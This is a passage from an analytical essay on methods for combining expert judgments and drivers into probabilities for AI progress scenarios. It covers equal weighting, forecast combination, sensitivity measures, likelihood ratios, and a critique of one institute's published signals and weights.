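| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights did better than the judges in every study. They also did better than fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, but two of those three rows cover the same students, so equal weights did better in two of three samples. The exception is the psychiatric study, which had by far the most data, with 861 patients for 11 test scores, or 78 per predictor. The study of first-year grades had nine students per predictor. This matches Dawes's rule of thumb that fitting weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor.

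Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in the weights hardly change the ranking. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated predictors, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is even higher if the predictors tend to rise and fall together.

People in these studies were much more useful for choosing the predictors than for combining them. In another study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

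This evidence counts against the appliedAI Institute's "structured judgment". The institute uses expert judgment to choose the drivers, as Dawes would recommend, but also to combine them. Its reasons for avoiding a formula would have to outweigh this evidence.

### Averaging forecasts of the same quantity

Economists have found something similar when combining forecasts. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to calculate the weights that minimize the combined forecast's error, but in practice simple averages often do as well or better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

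Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute this to errors in estimating the weights. Calculating the weights requires knowing how large each forecaster's errors are and how they are related, and a short record gives only a rough idea of both. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory by treating the weights as uncertain.

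For two unbiased forecasts, the expected squared error at a fixed weight *w* is

smallest possible error + (*w* − *w*\*)² × *V*,

where *w*\* is the best weight and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights miss the best weight by a fixed distance, *w*\* − 0.5. An estimated weight may be right on average but misses by a different amount each time. If its errors have nothing to do with the forecasts themselves, it does better than equal weights only when its typical error is smaller than that fixed distance.

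Suppose two forecasters have unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weight for the more accurate forecaster is 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.545, which is 0.045 above an equal weight of 0.5. An estimated weight improves on equal weights only if it is within about 0.045 of the best weight, and estimating it that precisely takes a long record of forecasts. Even the best weight would reduce the combined forecast's error variance only from 0.550 to 0.545.

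Claeskens and colleagues also ran a simulation a million times, each time estimating the weights from 30 past observations. When two forecasts were about equally good, the estimated best weights gave an error variance 3–4% larger than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weights reduced the error variance by up to about 15% compared with equal weights. A simpler estimate, which ignored how the two forecasters' errors were related, increased the variance by at most about 1% when the forecasts were similar, and reduced it almost as much as the estimated best weights when one was much better. Equal weights are therefore a good default for forecasters of similar quality, but a poor one when some are clearly better.

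Real forecasts favor simple averages less consistently than the word "puzzle" suggests. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) used a long-running survey of professional forecasters to form 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast real GDP for more than 40 of the same quarters. Simple averages beat estimated weights in about half the groups when tested on data not used to estimate the weights, and they require no estimation. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) tried many ways of combining forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, and only a few outperformed the simple average for economic growth and unemployment.

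Another reason to use equal weights is that the best weights may change. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) showed that averaging can do better than estimated weights when the process being forecast shifts abruptly. A forecaster who estimated weights from AI progress in the 2010s would have reason to distrust them now.

### Experts with different records

Other researchers argue against giving experts equal weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that first tests experts on questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give a range as well as a best guess. An expert gets one score for whether the true values fall inside her ranges about as often as she claims, and another for how narrow the ranges are. Her weight depends on the product of the two scores, and it can be zero if her ranges miss too often.

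Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Reusing the questions favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 studies. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights captured the true values more reliably on unseen questions. Cooke was also testing his own method, and a user who cares more about avoiding overconfidence than about precision could reasonably still prefer equal weights.

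These results are compatible with the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott and Liao found that professional forecasters of GDP make errors of similar size and tend to err in the same direction, which leaves little to gain from unequal weights. Many of the experts in Cooke's studies gave ranges that were far too narrow, so removing those experts helped a lot. Elliott and Liao reach a similar recommendation for forecasters who are equally accurate and whose errors are positively correlated. A plain average of their forecasts does worst when it would be best to drop some forecasters and average the rest.

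### Do AI drivers meet the conditions?

The results for predictors and forecasts depend on conditions that four AI drivers only partly meet:

| Condition | Four drivers of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Someone has chosen the right predictors | Doubtful, since compute is missing and robotics may be more a result than a cause |
| Each predictor pushes in a known direction, whatever the others do | Probably holds |
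| All predictors are on a common scale | Holds in the running example, but not for verbal assessments |
| There are too few past cases to fit weights | Holds, because there are none |
| The aim is to rank many cases | Fails, because there is only one outcome |
| All inputs are forecasts of the same quantity | Fails |

The lack of past cases rules out fitted weights. By Dawes's rule of thumb, four drivers would require 60 to 80 completed forecast periods. At 36 months each, that would take 180 to 240 years.

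A correlation measures whether a model puts cases in roughly the right order, not whether its numbers are right. Dawes defends judging models by correlation, arguing that most decisions are comparative. An admissions committee choosing the best applicants will admit the same people even if every predicted score is too high by the same amount. But a forecaster of AI scenarios has a single future to assess, so the number itself has to be right.

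The experiment with ellipses shows that an average can put cases in the right order and still badly understate the largest ones. The researchers gave each ellipse three numbers, for its size, shape and greyness, and calculated its value by multiplying these in pairs and adding up the products. An equally weighted average of the three numbers correlated 0.97 with that value, even though the formula never added the numbers themselves. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to average drivers that reinforce each other. But if all three numbers double from 1 to 2, their average doubles while the true value rises from 3 to 12.

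Averaging forecasts of the same quantity works because their errors cancel. If four economists forecast growth, one may be too high and another too low, and the average will probably be closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts. A 20% chance that robotics accelerates is an estimate for robotics alone, so it can be perfectly accurate even if AI progress as a whole is more likely to accelerate. In that case, it contains no error for the other three assessments to cancel.

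The absence of data is a good reason not to fine-tune the weights of an average, but it doesn't show that drivers should be averaged at all. The evidence does apply when several people each estimate the probability of the same scenario. The appliedAI Institute could ask ten people for their own estimates and take the simple average. Once it had a record of how they did on questions that resolve within months, such as the length of tasks AI systems can complete, it could give less weight to those who did badly. It would still have to assume that people who are good at short-term questions are also good at judging the next three years.

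### Changing the weights in the running example

If someone does average the drivers, the weights matter less than people might expect, and the list of drivers matters more:

| Weights | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four drivers equal | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Research automation counts double | 9 | 53 | 38 |
| Research automation split into two identical drivers | 9 | 53 | 38 |
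| Agents and research automation merged into one driver | 12 | 57 | 32 |
| Robotics left out | 7 | 53 | 40 |
| All weight on research automation | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All weight on robotics | 20 | 60 | 20 |

(Rounding makes the merged row add up to 101.) If research automation gets double weight, the divisor is five instead of four, and the probability of acceleration is (30 + 40 + 2 × 50 + 20) / 5 = 38%, three points more than with equal weights. Leaving robotics out and weighting the other drivers equally adds five points, and there is a decent case for leaving it out. If every driver gets between 15% and 40% of the weight, the probability of acceleration stays between 30.5% and 39.5%. Two people who agree on the list of drivers and the assessments can therefore disagree quite strongly about weights and still get similar results.

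Splitting a driver in two has the same effect as doubling its weight. The institute's name for research automation covers both AI research and software engineering, so another author could have listed these as two drivers. If both kept the original percentages, the probability of acceleration would rise from 35% to 38% without any new evidence about AI. Agents and research automation also overlap, because agents write much of the code, and an author who merged them and averaged their percentages would get 32%. The result of equal weighting therefore depends on how the drivers are divided, so that division needs to be justified first.

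Asking people for weights instead of setting them equal doesn't remove the problem. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives. People gave an objective more total weight when it was divided into more attributes. This bias appeared with several ways of asking, though its size varied. Fox and Clemen similarly found that respondents gave more probability to outcomes that were split into several categories.

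Weighting broad groups before dividing them can limit this problem. Someone might give research automation 25% and then split that between AI research and software engineering. The total would stay at 25% however many parts they distinguished. The broad groups would still need a justification, but there would be fewer of them to argue about.

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so no set of weights can put the probability of acceleration below 20% or above 50%. But if research automation took off and greatly sped up progress on architectures and agents, the combined effect could raise the probability of acceleration above that of any single driver. The fastest-driver rule, for example, gave 83%. An average can't represent this compounding because it assumes that each driver contributes the same amount whatever the others do. Putting more weight on research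 automation only moves the result closer to that driver's 50%.

Averages have a similar limit even when the inputs are forecasts of the same quantity. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts*, revisits a result by Clive Granger about forecasters who share public information but also have private information. Suppose the public information points to growth of 2%, and each of four analysts has separate news that justifies adding half a point. Each forecasts 2.5%, so the average is also 2.5%. Someone with all four pieces of news would add two points and forecast 4%. Granger's formula gives the same result by adding the four forecasts and subtracting the public forecast three times: 10 − 6 = 4. Similarly, separate good news about four drivers may justify a larger change than an average of the four assessments can show.

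In the example, averaging produces the appliedAI Institute's published figures of 5%, 50% and 45% only if agents and research automation each get a weight of 50% and architectures and robotics get zero, which is far from equal weighting. The example's percentages are invented, so this isn't evidence of how the institute reached its figures.

With equal weights, the four chances of acceleration would have to add up to 180% to produce the institute's figures. The institute takes continued pace as the baseline for both agents and robotics, so suppose it gave agents a 40% chance of acceleration and robotics 30%. Architectures and research automation would then need 110% between them, for example 50% and 60%. The institute could defend those numbers, but readers would probably want to see them, because a 60% chance that research automation accelerates is a much bolder claim than anything in its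 verbal assessment.

### Nominal weight and actual influence

Even in a plain average, a driver's weight need not match its influence on the result, because weights matter only to the extent that the inputs differ. In the running example, agents and research automation each have a 5% chance of a plateau, so moving weight from one to the other does not change the overall chance of a plateau.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure the actual influence of a variable in an index by its *main effect*:

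main effect of *X* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the index, and E[*Y* | *X*] is its average value among cases with a given value of *X*. The main effect is the share of the variation in the index that *X* accounts for. A variable that hardly varies has a small main effect whatever its weight, but a variable with a small weight can have a large main effect if it is correlated with several others.

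A driver's influence can differ greatly from its nominal weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index of AI progress is the equally weighted average of four drivers' speeds, which all vary by the same amount. The speeds of architectures, agents and research automation correlate with each other at 0.5, while that of robotics is uncorrelated with them. Robotics then has a main effect of 14%, and each of the other three has one of 57%. These add up to more than 100% because the three correlated drivers share much of their effect. Each driver has a nominal weight of 25%, but robotics has only a quarter of the influence of any other driver. To have the same influence, it would need twice the weight of each of the others.

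Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to five real indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that a variable's declared importance was often very different from its main effect. In many cases, because of how the variables were related, no set of positive weights would have produced the importance the index's developers wanted.

Similarly, in Denver, the ballistics experts' ratings of bullets for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly related, since both depend largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Equal weights on injury, danger to bystanders and stopping an attacker therefore gave roughly two-thirds of the weight to penetration and one-third to stopping an attacker. Someone who combined the first two into a single goal of "avoiding injury" and still used equal weights would have given each half.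 The city's new bullet was better than its old one on both counts, so any positive weights would have favoured the change, but the choice among the best available bullets could still depend on how people had listed the goals.

The appliedAI Institute says that its drivers count "roughly equally" and that research automation is the "key" swing factor. The difference between weight and influence also makes these statements easier to reconcile. Four drivers can have the same weight while one accounts for most of the variation in the result, if it is much more uncertain than the others or if they tend to move with it. However, the institute's own reason for calling research automation key is compounding, which equal weights in an average leave out.

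## Finding the driver that most separates the scenarios

Few people can follow every driver of AI progress closely, so it helps to know which one to watch. The *swing factor* is the driver with an uncertain outcome that most affects which scenario occurs. AI development would collapse without the internet, for example, but the internet isn't a swing factor because almost everyone expects it to survive the next three years.

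In the running example, suppose acceleration requires research automation to accelerate along with architectures or agents, and the drivers are independent. The accelerated scenario then has a probability of 29%. Learning how a single driver turns out would change that figure as follows:

| Driver | Chance of the accelerated scenario if the driver accelerates, % | If it doesn't, % | Difference, points |
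|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Agents | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Architectures | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Robotics | 29 | 29 | 0 |

If research automation accelerates, the scenario needs architectures or agents to accelerate too, which has a 58% chance. If agents accelerate, it needs only research automation to accelerate too, which has a 50% chance. If agents don't accelerate, it needs both architectures and research automation to accelerate, which has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance.

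The differences cover only the first condition. To include the second, we can use the main effect, the measure that Paruolo and colleagues applied to indices: the share of the variation in the result that one input accounts for. People who work with simulation models call it the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let the result be 1 if the accelerated scenario happens and 0 if it doesn't, which gives it a variance of 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206. For a driver that accelerates with probability *p* and makes a difference of *d*, the share is

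*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*² / 0.206.

The *d*² term represents the first condition and *p*(1 − *p*) the second. *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the driver's odds are even, and zero once the outcome is known. For research automation, the share is 0.25 × 0.58² / 0.206 = 41%. The share is 14% for agents, 9% for architectures and zero for robotics.

These shares add up to 64%. The other 36% comes from interactions, because each driver's effect depends on the others. Knowing the outcomes of both research automation and agents would account for 69% of the variance, well above the 55% sum of their separate shares. The outcome for agents matters much more if research automation has taken off, and not at all if it has failed.

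A related measure, the total-order index, also includes each driver's interactions with the others. It is 70% for research automation, 41% for agents, 31% for architectures and still zero for robotics. The sum exceeds 100% because each interaction is counted for every driver involved. An analyst should check this index before dropping a driver, since one with a small first-order share can still matter in combination with others.

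### When the swing factor changes

If new evidence raises research automation's chance of accelerating from 50% to 95%, the probability of the accelerated scenario rises to 55%. Research automation still makes a difference of 58 points, because the scenario remains impossible without it, but its first-order share falls to 6%. The share for agents rises to 43% and the share for architectures to 28%, so agents are now the main driver to watch. In this example, agents overtake research automation when research automation's chance of accelerating passes about 74%.

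If research automation instead had only a 5% chance of accelerating, its share of the uncertainty would be 57%, higher than at the start. But the accelerated scenario would have a probability of only 2.9%, so there would be little uncertainty to divide among the drivers.

The swing factor also depends on the combination rule. These are the differences, in percentage points, that each driver makes to the probability of acceleration under the rules discussed earlier:

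| Rule | Architectures | Agents | Research automation | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Slowest driver decides | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fastest driver decides | 24 | 28 | 34 | 21 |
| Research automation with architectures or agents | 30 | 35 | 58 | 0 |

If the slowest driver determines the outcome, robotics makes the most difference because it is the driver least likely to accelerate. If the drivers are averaged with equal weights, there is no clear swing factor. Someone who calls research automation the key driver is therefore making an assumption, perhaps unknowingly, about how the drivers combine.

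All of this assumed that the drivers are independent. If we add the earlier 15% chance of an investment boom that speeds up every driver, robotics helps predict the scenario even under the rule that leaves it out. If robotics accelerates, there is a 68% chance that a boom is under way. The probability of the accelerated scenario is then 66%, compared with 20% if robotics doesn't accelerate. This 46-point difference arises because faster robotics is evidence of a boom, which also speeds up the other drivers. Robotics is therefore worth watching, but under this rule a government couldn't make the accelerated scenario more likely by subsidising robots.

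### Sensitivity analysis in larger models

A common way to look for the most important input is to vary the inputs one at a time. The analyst sets every input to its most likely value, moves one to its low and high ends, notes how much the result changes, and then does the same for the next. These changes are often drawn as bars, with the longest at the top.

This can give badly wrong results when inputs interact. In the running example, if no driver accelerates at the starting point, switching research automation to acceleration changes nothing, because architectures and agents are both still too slow. Switching agents or architectures alone changes nothing either, because research automation has not accelerated. Every bar has a length of zero, although three of the four drivers matter. If all four drivers accelerate at the starting point, research automation gets the full bar, while agents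 and architectures get none because either is enough without the other.

The remedy is to vary the other inputs while studying one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) plots the median year in which AI can do 99% of AI research and development against each input, with the other inputs drawn from their whole ranges. The two inputs that delay that year the most are how quickly returns to improving software diminish and how slowly more capable AI leads to the automation of actual tasks. The other inputs have modest effects.

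This METR model is a simplified version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very fast progress. The larger model follows the automation of AI research through successive stages, and the swing factor changes along the way. In the first stage AI takes over coding, and the date depends largely on how the length of coding tasks that AI can complete continues to grow. After that, progress depends more on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding then helps less and less, because the simulated company is short of computing power to run its experiments.

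A sensitivity chart compares inputs within one model, so it can't show how much the results depend on the choice of model. For example, the December 2025 version of the AI Futures model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. Most of the difference came from a change in how the model treats AI's effect on research speed before coding is fully automated, and the modellers report that rebuilding the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. The running example depends even more on the choice of model, as the earlier comparison of combination rules showed.

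A chart also can't rank a factor that the model omits. One of the modellers put his own median for full coding automation at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. Data might be the swing factor, but it doesn't appear in the chart.

### Sorting the runs by outcome

Another approach begins with the outcomes. Hornberger and Spear described it in 1981 for environmental models whose inputs were very uncertain. The analyst runs the model many times with random inputs, divides the runs into those that produced the behaviour of interest and those that didn't, and compares the inputs of the two groups. An input that has the same distribution in both groups doesn't help separate them.

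Ten thousand runs of the running example would produce about 2,900 accelerated worlds and 7,100 others:

| Driver | Accelerates in this share of accelerated worlds, % | In this share of other worlds, % |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 100 | 30 |
| Agents | 69 | 28 |
| Architectures | 52 | 21 |
| Robotics | 20 | 20 |

The table gives the same ranking as Sobol indices but is easier to explain to someone unfamiliar with variance. It also works when the model is a black box and when the scenarios have complicated boundaries.

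Looking at each input separately can still miss combinations of inputs. In 2010 Bryant and Lempert developed the idea into *scenario discovery*, in which software searches the runs for a few simple conditions that together pick out an outcome. Two numbers measure how well the conditions do this. *Coverage* is the share of runs with that outcome that meet the conditions, and *density* is the share of runs meeting the conditions that have the outcome.

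"Research automation accelerates" has a coverage of 100% and a density of 58%. It catches every accelerated world but also produces many false alarms. Adding "and agents accelerate" raises the density to 100% but lowers coverage to 69%, because it leaves out the worlds where architectures alone caused the acceleration. The better description depends on the use. An early-warning system should probably accept false alarms, while someone writing a story about acceleration would want conditions that reliably lead to it.

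The modeller has to supply the rule that assigns each combination of drivers to a scenario, so a clear answer from the software may only repeat the modeller's assumptions. This is certainly true of a model with four inputs and a one-line rule. The methods are more useful for models with dozens of inputs, where modellers can't foresee which ones will matter.

### What a signal can separate

The outcome of research automation will not become clear on a particular day. Until the period ends, forecasters have only signals, such as benchmark scores and sales figures. Even a signal about the right driver may not separate the scenarios.

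What counts is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the signal is under one scenario than under another. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster starts with 10% for plateau, 55% for continued pace and 35% for acceleration, and AI then passes a difficult coding test. She thinks a pass was five times as likely under either of the faster scenarios as under a plateau. Multiplying gives 10 : 275 : 175, and dividing each by the total gives 2%, 60% and 38%. The chance of acceleration rises by three points because both faster scenarios gain probability from the plateau. The odds between continued pace and acceleration are still 55 to 35, so the result doesn't help her distinguish between those two.

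A signal twice as likely under acceleration as under either of the others does separate them:

| | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Signal five times likelier under both faster scenarios | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| Signal twice as likely under acceleration | 7 | 41 | 52 |
| That signal counted twice | 5 | 27 | 68 |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make. If the same fact appears once as news about agents and again as news about research automation, a forecaster may multiply by two both times and put acceleration at 68% instead of 52%.

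Few signals are exact copies of each other, but many overlap. Two coding tests usually rise together, so the result of one is partly predictable from the other. The ratio for the second test has to take the first result as known:

P(second result | acceleration, first result) / P(second result | no acceleration, first result).

If each test has a ratio of 2 on its own, but the second has a ratio of only 1.2 after the first, together they multiply the odds by 2.4 instead of 4. The forecast becomes 7%, 37% and 56%.

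A result that everyone expects has a ratio close to 1, however impressive it is, and a surprising result can also have a ratio close to 1. In a survey that closed in December 2025, experts predicted how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* calls performance on such tasks a useful indicator for AI that helps improve AI. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

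The four-year miss is weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds. A reader pointed out under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them had solved three different problems. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. If forecasters usually guess too low on benchmarks, another low guess is evidence about forecasters as much as about AI, and a forecaster should expect such surprises under continued pace too.

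### The appliedAI Institute's signals

The appliedAI Institute tracks 21 signals, five or six for each driver. Two have labels that point only to acceleration (P3). ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, is labeled "Trending toward P3", and the share of code that AI writes is labeled "Strong P3 signal". Two others have labels that name both continued pace (P2) and acceleration. The remaining 17 have labels such as "Rapid improvement" or "Incremental only", which name no scenario. The institute concludes that the evidence on agents "strongly" supports P2/P3, and it draws the same conclusion about robotics.

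The institute already gives a plateau only 5%, so evidence of that kind can barely change its forecast. If it ruled out a plateau and split the 5% in proportion between the other two scenarios, acceleration would rise from 45% to 47%. Strong results from agents and robots may well justify the 95% for the two faster scenarios combined, but they are little help in deciding how to divide it, and nearly all of the institute's uncertainty is about that division.

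Some of the evidence also appears more than once. The institute uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked problems from real software projects, as a signal for both agents and research automation, citing the same model's score of 79.2% both times. Anthropic's self-reported figure of about 90% AI-written code appears under the signal for AI-written code, as evidence that AI is improving AI, and in the conclusion about research automation. Because the institute uses judgement and not a formula, nobody can show that it counted either number twice. But a reader who goes from driver to driver may mistake these repeated, encouraging coding results for separate evidence.

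Each signal also has a confidence rating. Compute investment has a high rating because the data are public and easy to verify. That is a good reason to trust the data, but it doesn't show that compute investment separates the scenarios. The institute treats compute as a baseline condition, which suggests that it doesn't separate them.

The thresholds are harder to defend:

- In the descriptions of agents, a SWE-bench score approaching 90% belongs to continued pace and one above 95% to acceleration. Elsewhere on the page, anything above 90% points to acceleration.
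- Sales of more than 50,000 humanoid robots a year describe continued pace. The list of events that would change the probabilities includes 50,000 robots in commercial use, and there they make acceleration more likely.
- A productivity gain of 50–70% in software engineering describes continued pace, while AI writing at least 90% of code describes acceleration. Anthropic reports a gain of 67% along with its 90%, so its two figures belong to different scenarios.

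The last case shows why the choice of measure matters. AI could write nearly all the code at a company while people still spend most of their time deciding what to build and checking the result. Productivity seems the better measure of how much AI speeds up research, and by that measure the institute's best evidence for acceleration fits the continued-pace scenario.

One of the events on its list may have happened before the list appeared. Reports from several laboratories that AI writes most of their research code would raise the probability of acceleration, but the same page cites a *Fortune* report that AI generates most of the code at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Research code may differ, or the 45% may already account for this evidence, in which case it shouldn't raise the estimate again.

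Five of the eight events on the list would make acceleration more likely, two would make a plateau more likely, and the effect of the eighth, a geopolitical disruption, depends on the circumstances. The list omits the case where none of these events happens, which should also change the probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a breakthrough in architectures this year, which would raise the probability of acceleration from 45% to 60%. Then a year without a breakthrough has to lower it to about 39%, since 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 38.6 ≈ 45. An outlook that is updated only when one of the events happens will drift towards acceleration over time.

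### Is research automation the swing factor?

The appliedAI Institute chose research automation as its swing factor because it could speed up the other drivers. That reason is plausible, though the strength of the feedback is disputed. The institute's account is less clear about whether the outcome is still in doubt. In one place it calls the loop in which better AI produces better AI "operational, not theoretical". In its reading for the signal that tracks this loop, it finds "strong emerging evidence" but says the loop can't yet sustain itself, because people still provide direction, novelty and judgement.

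Both statements can be true if they concern different things. AI clearly helps with AI research now, so a driver defined that way would be settled. It is still uncertain whether AI will go from assisting research to driving it. The institute identifies this step as the threshold to watch, and the swing factor should be that narrower question. It is also the part with the weakest measurement. The reading rests mostly on statements by company leaders and on the code figure, while the tests with precise scores measure programming.

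The institute's 45% probability for the accelerated scenario limits how likely AI-driven research can be. If acceleration requires AI-driven research, that research must have at least a 45% chance. If AI-driven research is enough to cause acceleration, its chance can be at most 45%. Someone who believes both must put it at exactly 45%, since either both would happen or neither would. AI-driven research would then be a perfect swing factor, but predicting it would be no easier than predicting acceleration itself.

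People who agree on the facts can also disagree about the ratio. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes observers who take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration, and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If people in the first group consider this evidence three times as likely under acceleration as under the other scenarios, they should move from 10/55/35 to 6/32/62. People in the second group, with a ratio of 1, should stay at 10/55/35. More of the same evidence will widen the gap between the two groups' probabilities, so a useful signal has to be one whose meaning they agree on beforehand.

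### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

Several groups have tried to find such signals by asking people, most simply by asking them what matters. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, held a two-day workshop with about 20 experts and professional forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how suddenly AI advances and whether companies and countries cooperate. Experts then named developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them, and the organisers turned roughly the top 20 into policies and forecasting questions.

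The ranking came before the forecasts. An expert can rank a development highly because its effects would be large, even if it is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Most questions were also about what policies would achieve. For example, the median forecast probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on computer hardware policy. With five or six people answering each question, Metaculus advised readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

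In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This is close to asking for the swing factor, but the institute's summary reports the AGI dates and not the factors. Even a full list would show only which factors meet the first condition, since experts might all name computing power as an enabler and all expect there to be enough of it. To find the swing factor, the institute would also need each expert's probability that a factor will be present, and their probability of AGI with and without it.

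*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same institute, collected those numbers. Its aim was to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person named events at least 10% likely that would greatly raise (or sometimes lower) the risk, and the researchers wrote 75 precise questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the risk if it did or didn't happen.

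McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its *value of information*. For an event *c* and a final outcome *U*, it is

P(*c*) × KL(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability is from an old one. The formula weights each possible change in probability by how likely it is, so it accounts for both conditions for a swing factor. Dividing by the highest possible value gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. In the running example, that share is 44% for research automation, 12% for agents, 7% for architectures and zero for robotics, close to the shares of variance.

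The formula usually ranks likely events above dramatic ones. Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration a 29% chance. Learning whether an event with a 1% chance had happened would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, even if the event would make acceleration certain. An event with even odds that would move her only to 39% or 19% would remove 4%. People don't seem to find this natural. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the researchers regretted not asking them for the probability of each one.

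Superforecasters gave the top rating to the question of whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet with an ineffectual response. The answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty. A question about revenue from deep learning ranked third, at 1.7%. When 13 questions were compared with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, nine of the 13 did better than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones.

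That comparison favours the interviews, since people on forecasting platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. It also relies on eight people's quick guesses about improbable events. The low scores are probably the more important result, because even the best question left about 94% of the uncertainty.

The study also suggests that swing factors differ from person to person. Superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while experts, who were more worried to begin with, were more interested in whether developers had made AI safe. Combinations of conditions also mattered. Ten of the 25 questions on AI safety joined conditions from different themes, eight of them with "and". In the running example, the most informative question would also be a combination, whether research automation accelerates *and* either architectures or agents do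 too.

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and people concerned about AI spent dozens of hours on each other's arguments. The median pair still differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions, due in 2030, to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about things nobody would observe by then.

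Questions about the speed of AI progress over a few years should do better, because the signals are closer to the outcome. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, at some point before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

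METR then asked both groups how particular test results would change their estimates. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, because many already expected that by 2027. One participant added that developers would train to the test, perhaps unintentionally.

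Of the signals in these studies, the month-long projects come closest to separating continued pace from acceleration, but only for superforecasters. The experts' median barely moved, perhaps because they already thought such a result likely or because they thought it mattered little. We can't tell which from the medians. A superforecaster who held both median views, 8% overall and 18% given the result, could give the result at most a 44% chance, since 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. If she gave it a 30% chance, success would raise her forecast to 18% and failure would lower it to about 4%.

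The pilot was small, and it defined acceleration more narrowly than the appliedAI Institute does. METR also asked about four extreme outcomes, such as the world's energy use halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each outcome, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. For someone worried about those outcomes, the swing factor may be how society and the physical economy respond to fast AI progress, which none of the four drivers covers.

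## Compounding effects between drivers

The appliedAI Institute singles out research automation because it could speed up the other drivers. People usually mean this by "compounding", but they also use the word for two other relationships, neither of which can make progress speed itself up.

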